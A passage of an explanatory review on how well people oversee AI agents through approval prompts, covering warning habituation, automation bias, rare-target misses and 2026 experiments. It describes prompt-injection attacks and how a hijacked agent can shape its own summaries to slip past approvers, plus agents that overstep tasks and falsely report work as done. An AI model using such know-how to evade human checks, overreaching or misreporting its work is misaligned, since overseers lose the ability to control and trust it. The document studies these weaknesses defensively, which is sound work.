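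Agent prompts can also be much more frequent than browser warnings. Felt and colleagues reported in 2015 that most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month. Someone supervising an agent may see dozens of prompts a day, nearly all harmless, which is closer to the New York clinicians' situation and sometimes worse. The clinical evidence suggests that removing useless and repeated prompts would help such a person more than urging them to concentrate.

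In clinical studies, reviewers checked a sample of overridden alerts against patients' records to determine whether a high override rate reflected good judgment or neglect. Organisations that operate agents could similarly compare a sample of approved actions with what users had asked for. They would still need test injections to measure a catch rate.

When an agent is hijacked, the attacker's text can shape the proposed action, the file name and the explanation that the approver reads. None of these field studies reproduces that influence over the prompt. A site that carries malware cannot rewrite the browser's warning about it, drug-interaction alerts involve no attacker, and an attacker who floods a user with sign-in requests controls only their timing and number.

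## Laboratory studies of habituation, monitoring and rare events

Field records show how often people accept a prompt, but seldom why. In a laboratory, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as how often a warning repeats or how rare a threat is. They have found several separate reasons for declining scrutiny, and exhausted willpower is probably not the main one.

### Repeated warnings

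In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues studied habituation to security warnings using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further exposures.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tracked the decline in attention to warnings over a working week. Fifteen people aged 19 to 29 lay in a scanner for about half an hour on five consecutive days and rated the severity of warnings while a device tracked their eyes. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed at each showing, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per viewing on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight,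 but not enough to offset the decline. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline but did not increase the overnight recovery.

People who only glance at a familiar warning may still respond safely, so the researchers also ran an experiment that measured decisions. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three Android apps from an online store, without knowing that the researchers had built the store. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started. They saw about five permission screens a day, and more than a third of the screens included a forbidden permission.

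The share of risky apps that students rejected fell from 87 to 55 per cent when the screen always looked the same, but only to 76 per cent when its appearance kept changing.

This experiment comes close to measuring a catch rate for approvals. The students knew the rule, the screen showed the violation in plain words, and if they refused an app they only had to choose another. But by the end they were installing almost half of the apps they should have refused. The analysis covers only risky apps, so it cannot show whether students had stopped reading or had become more willing to accept everything.

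The risky apps also never harmed the students, who may therefore have decided that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that the students who saw changing screens were never harmed either, yet kept rejecting most risky apps. Habituation therefore probably explains much of the difference between the groups, but the lack of harm could explain why rejections fell in both.

An injected action may arrive after a long run of harmless requests that look just like it. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 online experiment in which people quickly dismissed the same dialog box several times before its text changed. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds.

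### Watching automation that usually works

In research on automation, complacency means failing to check a system because one expects it to work. In a classic experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people supervise an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were substantially worse than the others at detecting the system's failures. When supervision was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

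People in this experiment seem to have moved their attention to the work that appeared to need it. Complacency appeared when they had other work to do at the same time, and people usually delegate invoices to an agent so they can work on something else. A separate reviewer with no other duties might do better if told of the user's restrictions.

The result applies most directly to a person who watches an agent and can stop it, because nothing requires that person to look. An approval step requires a response, but an approver who is busy with something else can give one without reading the prompt.

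### Missed problems and bad advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, the person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. When it missed an event or gave wrong advice, the students who had it responded correctly far less often than those who had only their instruments. Some followed its advice even though their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

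*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report on this line of research, compares how people responded to the same events with and without an aid. It attributes the errors of omission to the aid itself rather than to a general tendency towards complacency. It also finds that people with the aid did modestly better on the events the aid handled correctly. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm its failures do.

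A user who approves report.csv because the agent proposed it commits an error of commission. If the agent leaked the invoice rows through a web request that needed no approval, and the user never looked because they were used to being asked about anything important, that would be an error of omission. Approval prompts might encourage errors of omission by leading users to assume that whatever happens without a prompt is safe.

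The comparison with the simulator is limited because those students had accurate instruments, while an approver may have only the agent's description and a file name.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested two common remedies, training people about automation bias and having them work in pairs. Training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This gives some support to the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, because approving a bad proposal is an error of commission. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error, which is discouraging for companies that add a second reviewer. However, crew members work together, whereas the Act's two-person rule for biometric matches requires each person to verify the match separately.

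Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in 2010 and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found that experts and novices are susceptible to both. They also concluded that training could not prevent automation bias, a more pessimistic view than the crew experiment suggests.

### Rare targets

Approvers also have to find something that rarely appears. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects in a simulated baggage screening task. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

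*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for answering "present" rose by 1.8 standard deviations, so they answered "absent" much more readily. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects, known in signal detection theory as sensitivity, did not reliably change. These results suggest that an approver who sees few attacks would become more lenient but no worse at telling attacks from legitimate requests.

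The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. The smaller studies reported the largest shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data. The shift was larger when participants were told after every trial whether they had been right. Approvers seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect on them. But approvers who never hear of any harm may take that as confirmation that their decisions were right.

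Most of these experiments put targets in 2 to 5 per cent of trials, far more often than attacks are likely to appear among approval prompts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, some of them much rarer. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. If frequency was the main cause, an approver could be alert to familiar attacks, such as payments to strangers, and still miss an unusual one.

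Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in everyday work than in that session. This is strong evidence because the images were identical and the readers were specialists in a real clinic.

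### A wandering mind

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute many of the misses to mind wandering instead. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they analysed data from 60 online volunteers who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the volunteers reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

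People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. The group with rare targets also reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a target. Statistical models that used only mind wandering predicted misses at least as well as models that also included rarity. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains most, but probably not all, of the effect of rarity on misses.

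Dewis and colleagues found that mind wandering led to more false alarms as well as more misses. This implies lower sensitivity, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled results from Caruso and colleagues, who found no reliable change in sensitivity. The pooled results cover far more experiments, and Dewis and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their attention, so a change in threshold remains the better-supported explanation. Both sensitivity and threshold may change in someone who approves requests all day.

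### Attempts to restore vigilance

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods Wolfe's group tried for reducing the low-prevalence effect. Having two people search together did not help, nor did forcing people to respond more slowly. The only method that worked was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it lowered the threshold for reporting a target.

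*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people also missed fewer rare letters when researchers scattered trials with known targets and feedback through the task. The benefit was greatest for the letter that appeared most often in those trials and carried over poorly to the other letter. A company that tests its approvers with fake emails to strangers may therefore make them better at noticing strangers' addresses but not at noticing raw invoice rows sent to the auditor. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in a simulation of breast screening, planted cases were no better than having two people screen each case.

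False feedback can also lower the threshold. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses, and the participants then found more of the rare targets. The result supports the view that people set their thresholds by how common they believe targets to be, though an employer could hardly deceive its reviewers this way for long.

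Some misses happen because people answer too quickly. After answering "absent" hundreds of times, they may press the key before they have finished looking. In some experiments, people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A short delay before an approved email goes out would give an approver the same chance, but it would not help someone who never saw the problem.

### Tired or taught

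A popular explanation for approval fatigue is that every decision uses up some of a limited supply of willpower, and people who have run out approve whatever appears. The alternative explanation is that people learn from experience that prompts are usually harmless, and stop looking closely because it has never made a difference.

The willpower theory has fared badly in general tests. In 2016, 23 laboratories coordinated by Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis repeated a standard experiment on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. The studies of warnings and automation also fit learning better:

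| Situation | If willpower runs out | If people learn what to expect | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| About five permission screens a day | Little or no decline | Decline over weeks | Rejections of risky apps fell over three weeks |
| Fixed and changing warnings mixed in one session | Equal decline for both | Slower decline for changing warnings | Slower decline for changing warnings |
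| A night without warnings | Full recovery | Partial recovery, through forgetting | Partial recovery |
| Supervising automation with no other task | Detection may still decline | Depends on what else needs attention | Very efficient detection |

The second row is the most informative because the same people saw both kinds of warning within the same half hour, so general tiredness should have affected both. Vance and colleagues also included new images each day to help separate tiredness from habituation.

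These experiments don't show that tiredness is harmless, because nobody in them approved requests for eight hours. On a long shift, exhaustion could well add to the effect of what people have learned.

Approvers need breaks and shorter shifts if exhaustion is the main problem. But if the main problem is that they have learned to expect harmless prompts, they will still expect them after a rest. Removing harmless prompts would change that expectation, because a larger share of the remaining ones would deserve attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation along with fewer, better-chosen requests, which is sensible while the balance between the two causes is unknown. However, the laboratory evidence supports cutting the number of prompts more strongly than scheduling rests between them.

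### Skills that fade over years

Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and three weeks. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that attention followed a similar pattern over five days and within a single session, and they argue that short studies are a fair substitute for longer ones. That is reasonable for how people look at warnings over a week, but it is weak evidence about someone who has supervised an agent for two years.

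Students and paid volunteers also have less at stake than a person whose own money or customers are at risk. This could make them less careful than real approvers, but they may equally be more careful because they know they are being studied. Participants in the visual search experiments could recognise a target, such as a letter T, by its shape, whereas an approver may need to remember an instruction from that morning to recognise an injected action. Nobody designed the experimental targets to look innocent, as an attacker would.

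Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* described a problem that develops more slowly. As Mitchell and colleagues explain her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is happening, which leaves them least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Someone who used to prepare the auditor's summary by hand would know that it runs to about a dozen lines, and might be startled by a file with 900. After two years of leaving the job to an agent, the same person may no longer remember how long the file should be.

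Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence they cite is more limited than that claim. It includes an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model (which they call "initial evidence"), and research on software developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. These studies make a loss of skill plausible, but none measured whether people who supervise agents for months catch fewer harmful actions.

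They also describe a possible feedback loop, in which developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them. If tired users approve any action that comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training would reward agents for writing such summaries, and users would then check even less. Each step is credible, but the paper presents the loop as a risk and does not demonstrate it in a deployed system.

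Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a plan that the user has to follow and authorise as it runs. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI to preserve their skills. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, much as airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images of baggage. An approver who misses a planted error could take a break, move to other work or retrain. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

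## Experiments on people approving agent actions

The laboratory studies of warnings, automation and rare targets mostly predate AI agents. Two controlled experiments from August 2026 tested approval of agents' actions directly. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 14 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. In the other, people without software backgrounds refused about 60 per cent of the actions that went beyond an agent's task, but far fewer when they had written standing rules beforehand.

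### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands its automatic reviewer blocked.

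Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only the reviewer or only the testers caught. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands and the reviewer blocked 89 per cent. Together they caught 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone.

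The testers and the reviewer would have caught slightly more commands between them if their mistakes had been independent. If the testers had refused 13.6 per cent of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, they would have caught about 16, but they caught 6. Commands that looked harmless to the reviewer probably looked harmless to people too. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so one or two subtle ones shown to many testers might account for much of the overlap in what both missed.

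On these numbers, adding a person who sees the same prompt as the reviewer is hardly worthwhile, because someone would have to answer every ordinary prompt in 1,053 sessions to gain six refusals. However, the testers weren't working on their own project, so they lacked a real user's main advantage of knowing wishes that nobody typed into the prompt.

The reviewer could instead flag suspicious commands and let a person decide. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked. If people answered flagged prompts the same way, this arrangement would stop only 13 per cent of the dangerous commands. But Anthropic's testers never saw a flag, and people who did would probably reject more of the dangerous commands, since browser users heed most malware warnings.

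### Early and late in a session

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence so far that people scrutinise an agent's requests less as they see more of them.

But most of the failure was present early in the sessions, when testers already approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Even if shorter sessions or fewer prompts kept everyone at that level, testers would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands. The testers may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work, trusted the agent, or seen no reason to protect a test environment.

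Some of the decline may also reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. People who answer quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have had a larger share of careless testers to begin with.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands, so their sensitivity (d′) can't be calculated exactly. Claude Code's users refuse about 3 per cent of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their sensitivity was about 0.8 overall and about 0.2 after 50 prompts, when they could barely tell harmful commands from harmless ones. However, if they also refused harmless commands less often as the session went on, their sensitivity fell by less.

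### Whether real users would do better

A developer whose own files were at risk might well be more careful. A tester who notices a destructive command in a disposable test environment can reasonably let it run, and this is scored the same as failing to notice it. Early laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

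A real prompt injection would probably be harder to spot. Nobody had hijacked the agent in this experiment, so it didn't lead up to the dangerous command or offer a reason for it. An attacker can choose an action that suits the task and have the agent justify it. All the commands were also meant to be clearly dangerous, so the experiment didn't test requests like the one to send report.csv, which is dangerous because of what the agent did earlier. Anthropic ran separate prompt injection tests, but those involved no human approvers.

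The choice of clear cases also makes the automatic reviewer look better than it is. In March, Anthropic had reported that the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. Some of the 52 cases were in the collection because an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects do catch some real mistakes.

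*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the reviewer on deliberately ambiguous cases, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The miss rate was much higher than Anthropic had reported, partly because the reviewer did not check file edits. This suggests that the 89 per cent figure applies only to obvious dangers.

Anthropic also had a stake in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default. It does not list the commands or describe the testers' experience. The choice of commands and testers could have changed the size of the gap, although it is hard to see how it could have reversed a result of 800 to 6. The company concedes that its comparison is with an average user. In March it wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still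 recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Outside criticism

The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his weblog that he agreed with the main conclusion that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

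Willison's example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before it runs the tests. The download program sends the user's data to an attacker. Willison was not sure how any version of auto mode could stop this. A human approver would have the same difficulty, because the command would look like routine preparation. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic updated its announcement in October to say that auto mode was coming to most of its apps, but the update does not address his example or add a new test of human approvers.

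### Players who expected threats

People recognise many dangerous commands when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of a public browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7 per cent of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk.

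Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 per cent of commands that the company also considered clearly dangerous. The two sets of commands may differ, and people who choose to play a security game are probably more alert and knowledgeable than average. Still, the gap is so wide that ignorance of what the commands do is unlikely to fully explain the testers' approvals. About 34 per cent of the commands in the game were threats, so players had good reason to read them.

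This alertness also led players to block many safe commands. In 45 per cent of cases they blocked a command that clears old build files, and in 59 per cent they blocked one that points to a company's internal software source. A workplace with that many false refusals would soon look for a way to turn the prompts off. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

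Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, a familiar kind of command that runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. They approved it 65 per cent of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Across three commands of this kind, players missed the attack 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.4 per cent for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code. Showing the relevant history on screen was not enough to prevent these mistakes, although players with more time might have read it.

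The miss rate also rose towards the end of runs, whether players had answered many commands or few. Fatigue could explain this, but the game's author suggests that players may also have rushed to fit in a few more answers before time ran out.

### Standing rules and the people who write them

Anthropic's October update extends automatic review to apps for people who may never have read a shell command, although the company says its data are specific to Claude Code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people more like those users. Yan recruited US residents through an online testing service, excluded software industry workers, and analysed the decisions of 113 people.

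They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and tidying up travel plans. The assigned tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond those tasks. For example, the assistant wanted to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read the user's private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions, but the groups had different ways of deciding:

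- With per-action approval, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automatic review, a language model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant.
- With standing rules, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

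| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who had to approve or refuse each action let 94 per cent of the required ones run, so their false refusal rate was about 6 per cent. Combined with the 59.6 per cent catch rate, this gives a sensitivity of about 1.8, far above the rough estimate for Anthropic's testers. However, the participants had an easier job than the testers, because more than a third of the actions were overreach, the screen described the actions in everyday words, and the instructions told participants that their job was to make decisions.

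The poor result for standing rules is more surprising, since a rule made calmly in advance ought to protect people from a hasty click. After adjusting for differences among the actions and their order, Yan estimates that the group using standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and automatic review was 14.5 points, but not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

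### Why the rules did so little

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules: 114 "ask" rules, which only postpone the decision, 16 "never" rules and 10 "allow" rules. The participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 run, and the "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them (66.8 per cent). Participants had therefore explicitly approved about nine-tenths of the overreach actions that ran.

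Participants relied on "ask" partly because the categories were broad. A user who forbids all spending can't get the airport ride they requested, but allowing all spending may also let the agent buy the lounge pass. Private information posed no such conflict, because "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category and 10 chose "never". Choosing "ask" was understandable, since they could not know which actions would come up.

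The reason they approved so much when asked is less clear. In the group with per-action approval, people approved 40.3 per cent of the same seven kinds of action. Selection could explain part of the difference, because participants who strongly opposed an action might have chosen "never" and so avoided the prompt. It cannot explain all of it, because if the assistant had asked about all 245 actions and participants had refused every one that their rules settled in advance, they would still have approved 133, or 54 per cent.

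Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, or the groups may have contained different sorts of people. Yan did not collect participants' reasons and does not claim to know the cause. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, which was therefore a poor guide to how much overreach they had blocked.

The recruitment adds some uncertainty. The software first assigned people to groups at random, but the standing-rules group was too small, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. These later recruits did not create the result, because the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25 points, in the original random sample. However, only 16 people in that sample used standing rules.

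### Whether approving overreach is a mistake

Users may approve an action they did not request because they like the idea. In the per-action approval group, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21 per cent let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Few users would consider approving the phone call a failure of oversight. Excluding the call raises that group's catch rate from 60 to 68 per cent, and the standing-rules group still approved many more of the remaining prompts than the per-action group did.

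Participants' earlier answers give a better indication of mistakes. Before the simulated day, Yan asked everyone whether an assistant should do various things automatically, ask first or never do them. In the standing-rules group, "ask" rules produced 56 prompts to approve overreaching actions that the same person had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but nearly half of the group approved at least one such action within about 15 minutes.

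In the automatic-review group, a model flagged actions and participants made the final decision. The model referred all seven overreach actions to participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Blocking every referred action would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions, including the ride to the airport. Participants were therefore useful for allowing legitimate actions but much less reliable at stopping overreach. The flag was also a weak warning, since the instructions said only that the assistant would ask when it was unsure.

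### What Yan's result means for prompt injection

In this experiment, the assistant overreached on its own, without an attacker. People would presumably approve an injected action just as often if it produced the same screen, such as a request to read private messages, because they could not see the cause. But attackers tend to want things that users would never accept, like a transfer to a stranger's account, which might be easier to recognise than a $12 insurance policy.

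The simulation put no one's money or messages at risk, and it took about 11 minutes on average, which is too short to show much about fatigue over a working day. People with standing rules saw about seven fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but setting up the rules used up much of the time saved. The setup time would matter less over a longer period.

Real standing rules would also be less accurate than those in the experiment, where Yan assigned each action to its category by hand. A working system has to do this automatically, and Yan built one that uses a language model to sort tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. The tests did not include tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which an attacker might supply.

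### How common the bad actions were

Catch rates ranged from 45 per cent with the conventional prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested to about two-thirds in the browser game, with Yan's per-action group in between. In all three studies, between a third and a half of the requests were bad. In Anthropic's experiment, which had one dangerous prompt per session, the catch rate was only 13.6 per cent. Research on rare targets would predict this pattern. Attacks are rarer still in ordinary use, so Anthropic's experiment is the closest to it in this respect. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in their participants, their screens and what people knew to expect.

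Other work from 2026 supports parts of this picture but doesn't measure a catch rate. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they monitor an agent depends on the apparent risk, their trust in it, the time they have and how tired they are. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines as requests accumulate, and presents the results as a reason to run a study on people.

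As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated either Anthropic's experiment or Yan's. A useful replication would have developers work on their own projects, randomly vary how often and how late dangerous requests appear, and also record refusals of harmless requests. It could separate the effects of fatigue and of how rare dangerous requests are from the effect of participants not caring what happens in a test environment.

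## Experiments on people misled by an injected agent

In the August 2026 experiments, nobody tried to mislead the approver. In a real prompt injection, the agent that has read the attacker's text may also write the summary, reason and description that the approver relies on. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people working with agents that an attacker had compromised. Participants noticed something odd in 8.6 per cent of tasks when their only warning was a notice at the start, and in 25 per cent when an alert interrupted them. The study recorded what people noticed, not what they refused, so these figures don't show how often people would have stopped an attack.

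### Judging a delegate

People have learned to be wary of phishing emails, which arrive unasked and usually come from strangers, but an agent's request comes from an assistant that the user chose, gave a job to and has probably seen do that job well. Li and colleagues argue that delegation shifts the question people ask themselves from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" An approver with doubts may also ask the agent to explain itself, but the explanation then comes from the same compromised agent.

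*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even if every disclosed fact is true. It adds that a confident or warm tone can encourage people to delegate without giving them evidence that they should. In the invoice case, the agent could truthfully report that the figures in report.csv match the ledger but leave out that they are raw rows. Some of the attack texts in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) include instructions to keep the injected action out of the agent's reply.

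Agents also misreport their work when nobody has attacked them. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not open a requested file and, without telling the user, used a different one or made up a document and saved it under the requested name, so the work looked complete. In a *DecepEval* (2026) test that put agents under pressure, an agent reported that it had finished revoking a credential, although it had information showing that its tools had failed and the credential's status was unknown. An approver who catches a false description therefore can't tell from that alone whether an attack occurred.

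### Nine tasks, each with an attack

Li and colleagues recruited 329 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and excluded 26 for rushing, ignoring instructions or giving poor answers. About 39 per cent worked in IT or technical jobs, and 87 per cent used language models frequently or every day. Participants did not know the study was about attacks. Each did three of nine tasks in a simulated workplace with realistic CVs, code and a working email program. The tasks took 20 to 25 minutes, and the whole session, including surveys and a tutorial, lasted about 40 minutes.

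The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model, but this matters little because the study is about what people notice after an attack has worked. In trial runs, the attacks worked 98.9 per cent of the time. The last column of the table is inferred from the task descriptions.

| Task | What the attack did | What could have given it away |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Made the agent spell "University" as "Universität" | The word in the letter |
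| Choose a job candidate | Inflated one applicant's qualifications through an invisible layer in the CV | The visible CV |
| Write a medical report | Raised a patient's score on a depression questionnaire | The patient's answers, added up by hand |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misled the assessment through a comment in the code | The comment |
| Answer a question with sources | Made the agent turn off its web search and invent citations | The citations, if followed |
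| Recommend a software package | Led the agent to suggest a malicious package with a plausible name | The package's name or origin |
| Book an appointment and a flight | Carried health details over into the flight booking | The booking form |
| Handle email | Sent personal information to the attacker, then deleted the messages | Little, once the messages were gone |
| Compare transport options | Added $10 to a competitor's fare | The competitor's own price |

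A questionnaire for each task asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. The researchers counted "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the risk. They counted an attack as correctly identified only if the participant could also describe how it worked.

### Three kinds of warning

Li and colleagues report that they randomly assigned each participant to one type of warning:

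- A static notice appeared once, at the start of the experiment.
- A persistent reminder, consisting of an icon and a short warning, accompanied every reply from the agent.
- An interrupting alert stopped the work when the agent's output was suspicious, and the participant had to acknowledge it to continue.

| | Static notice | Persistent reminder | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, according to the results | 183 | 60 | 60 |
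| Noticed something unusual | 8.6% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Technical professionals | 6.8% | 18.4% | 22.2% |
| Other participants | 9.6% | 21.5% | 26.5% |

Participants correctly identified the attack 2.7 per cent of the time with the static notice and apparently 17.2 per cent of the time with the alert, although the paper calls the latter figure a perception rate in one place.

The abstract presents 8.6 per cent as a share of participants, but it appears to be a share of answers, with three answers per person. On that reading, participants noticed something in 47 of 549 tasks with the notice, 36 of 180 with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert. The total, 128 of 909, matches the paper's overall rate of 14.1 per cent. The paper also counts 85 people who perceived an attack, so 28 per cent of participants noticed something at least once. That is more encouraging than the abstract suggests,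 but the rate per task matters more to an attacker who needs only one task to go wrong.

A more serious problem is that the method description gives nearly equal groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while the results use groups of 183, 60 and 60. An even random split would almost never produce such unequal groups. If the researchers recruited or assigned some people separately, differences between the groups might explain part of the apparent effect of the warnings. Some real effect is still likely, because the static notice did so much worse than the other two. The five-point gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance.

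The alert was meant to stop participants at the suspicious output, but they still said they had noticed nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks. It helped most where the problem was easy to check. For cover letters, the share who noticed something rose from 6.3 per cent with the notice to 40 per cent with the alert, and for web search it rose from 9.8 to 50 per cent. It rose only from 7.9 to 15 per cent for transport and from 9.3 to 15 per cent for email. Each alert figure probably comes from about 20 people, so 15 per cent would be three people.

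Li and colleagues conclude that warnings should interrupt people and make checking easy. A simpler explanation for the email result may be that the agent had deleted the evidence.

Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who missed an attack despite the reminder or the alert often said afterwards that they trusted agents more, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". An approval prompt might have the same effect if users take it as a sign that the application is protecting them.

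### Absorbed in the task

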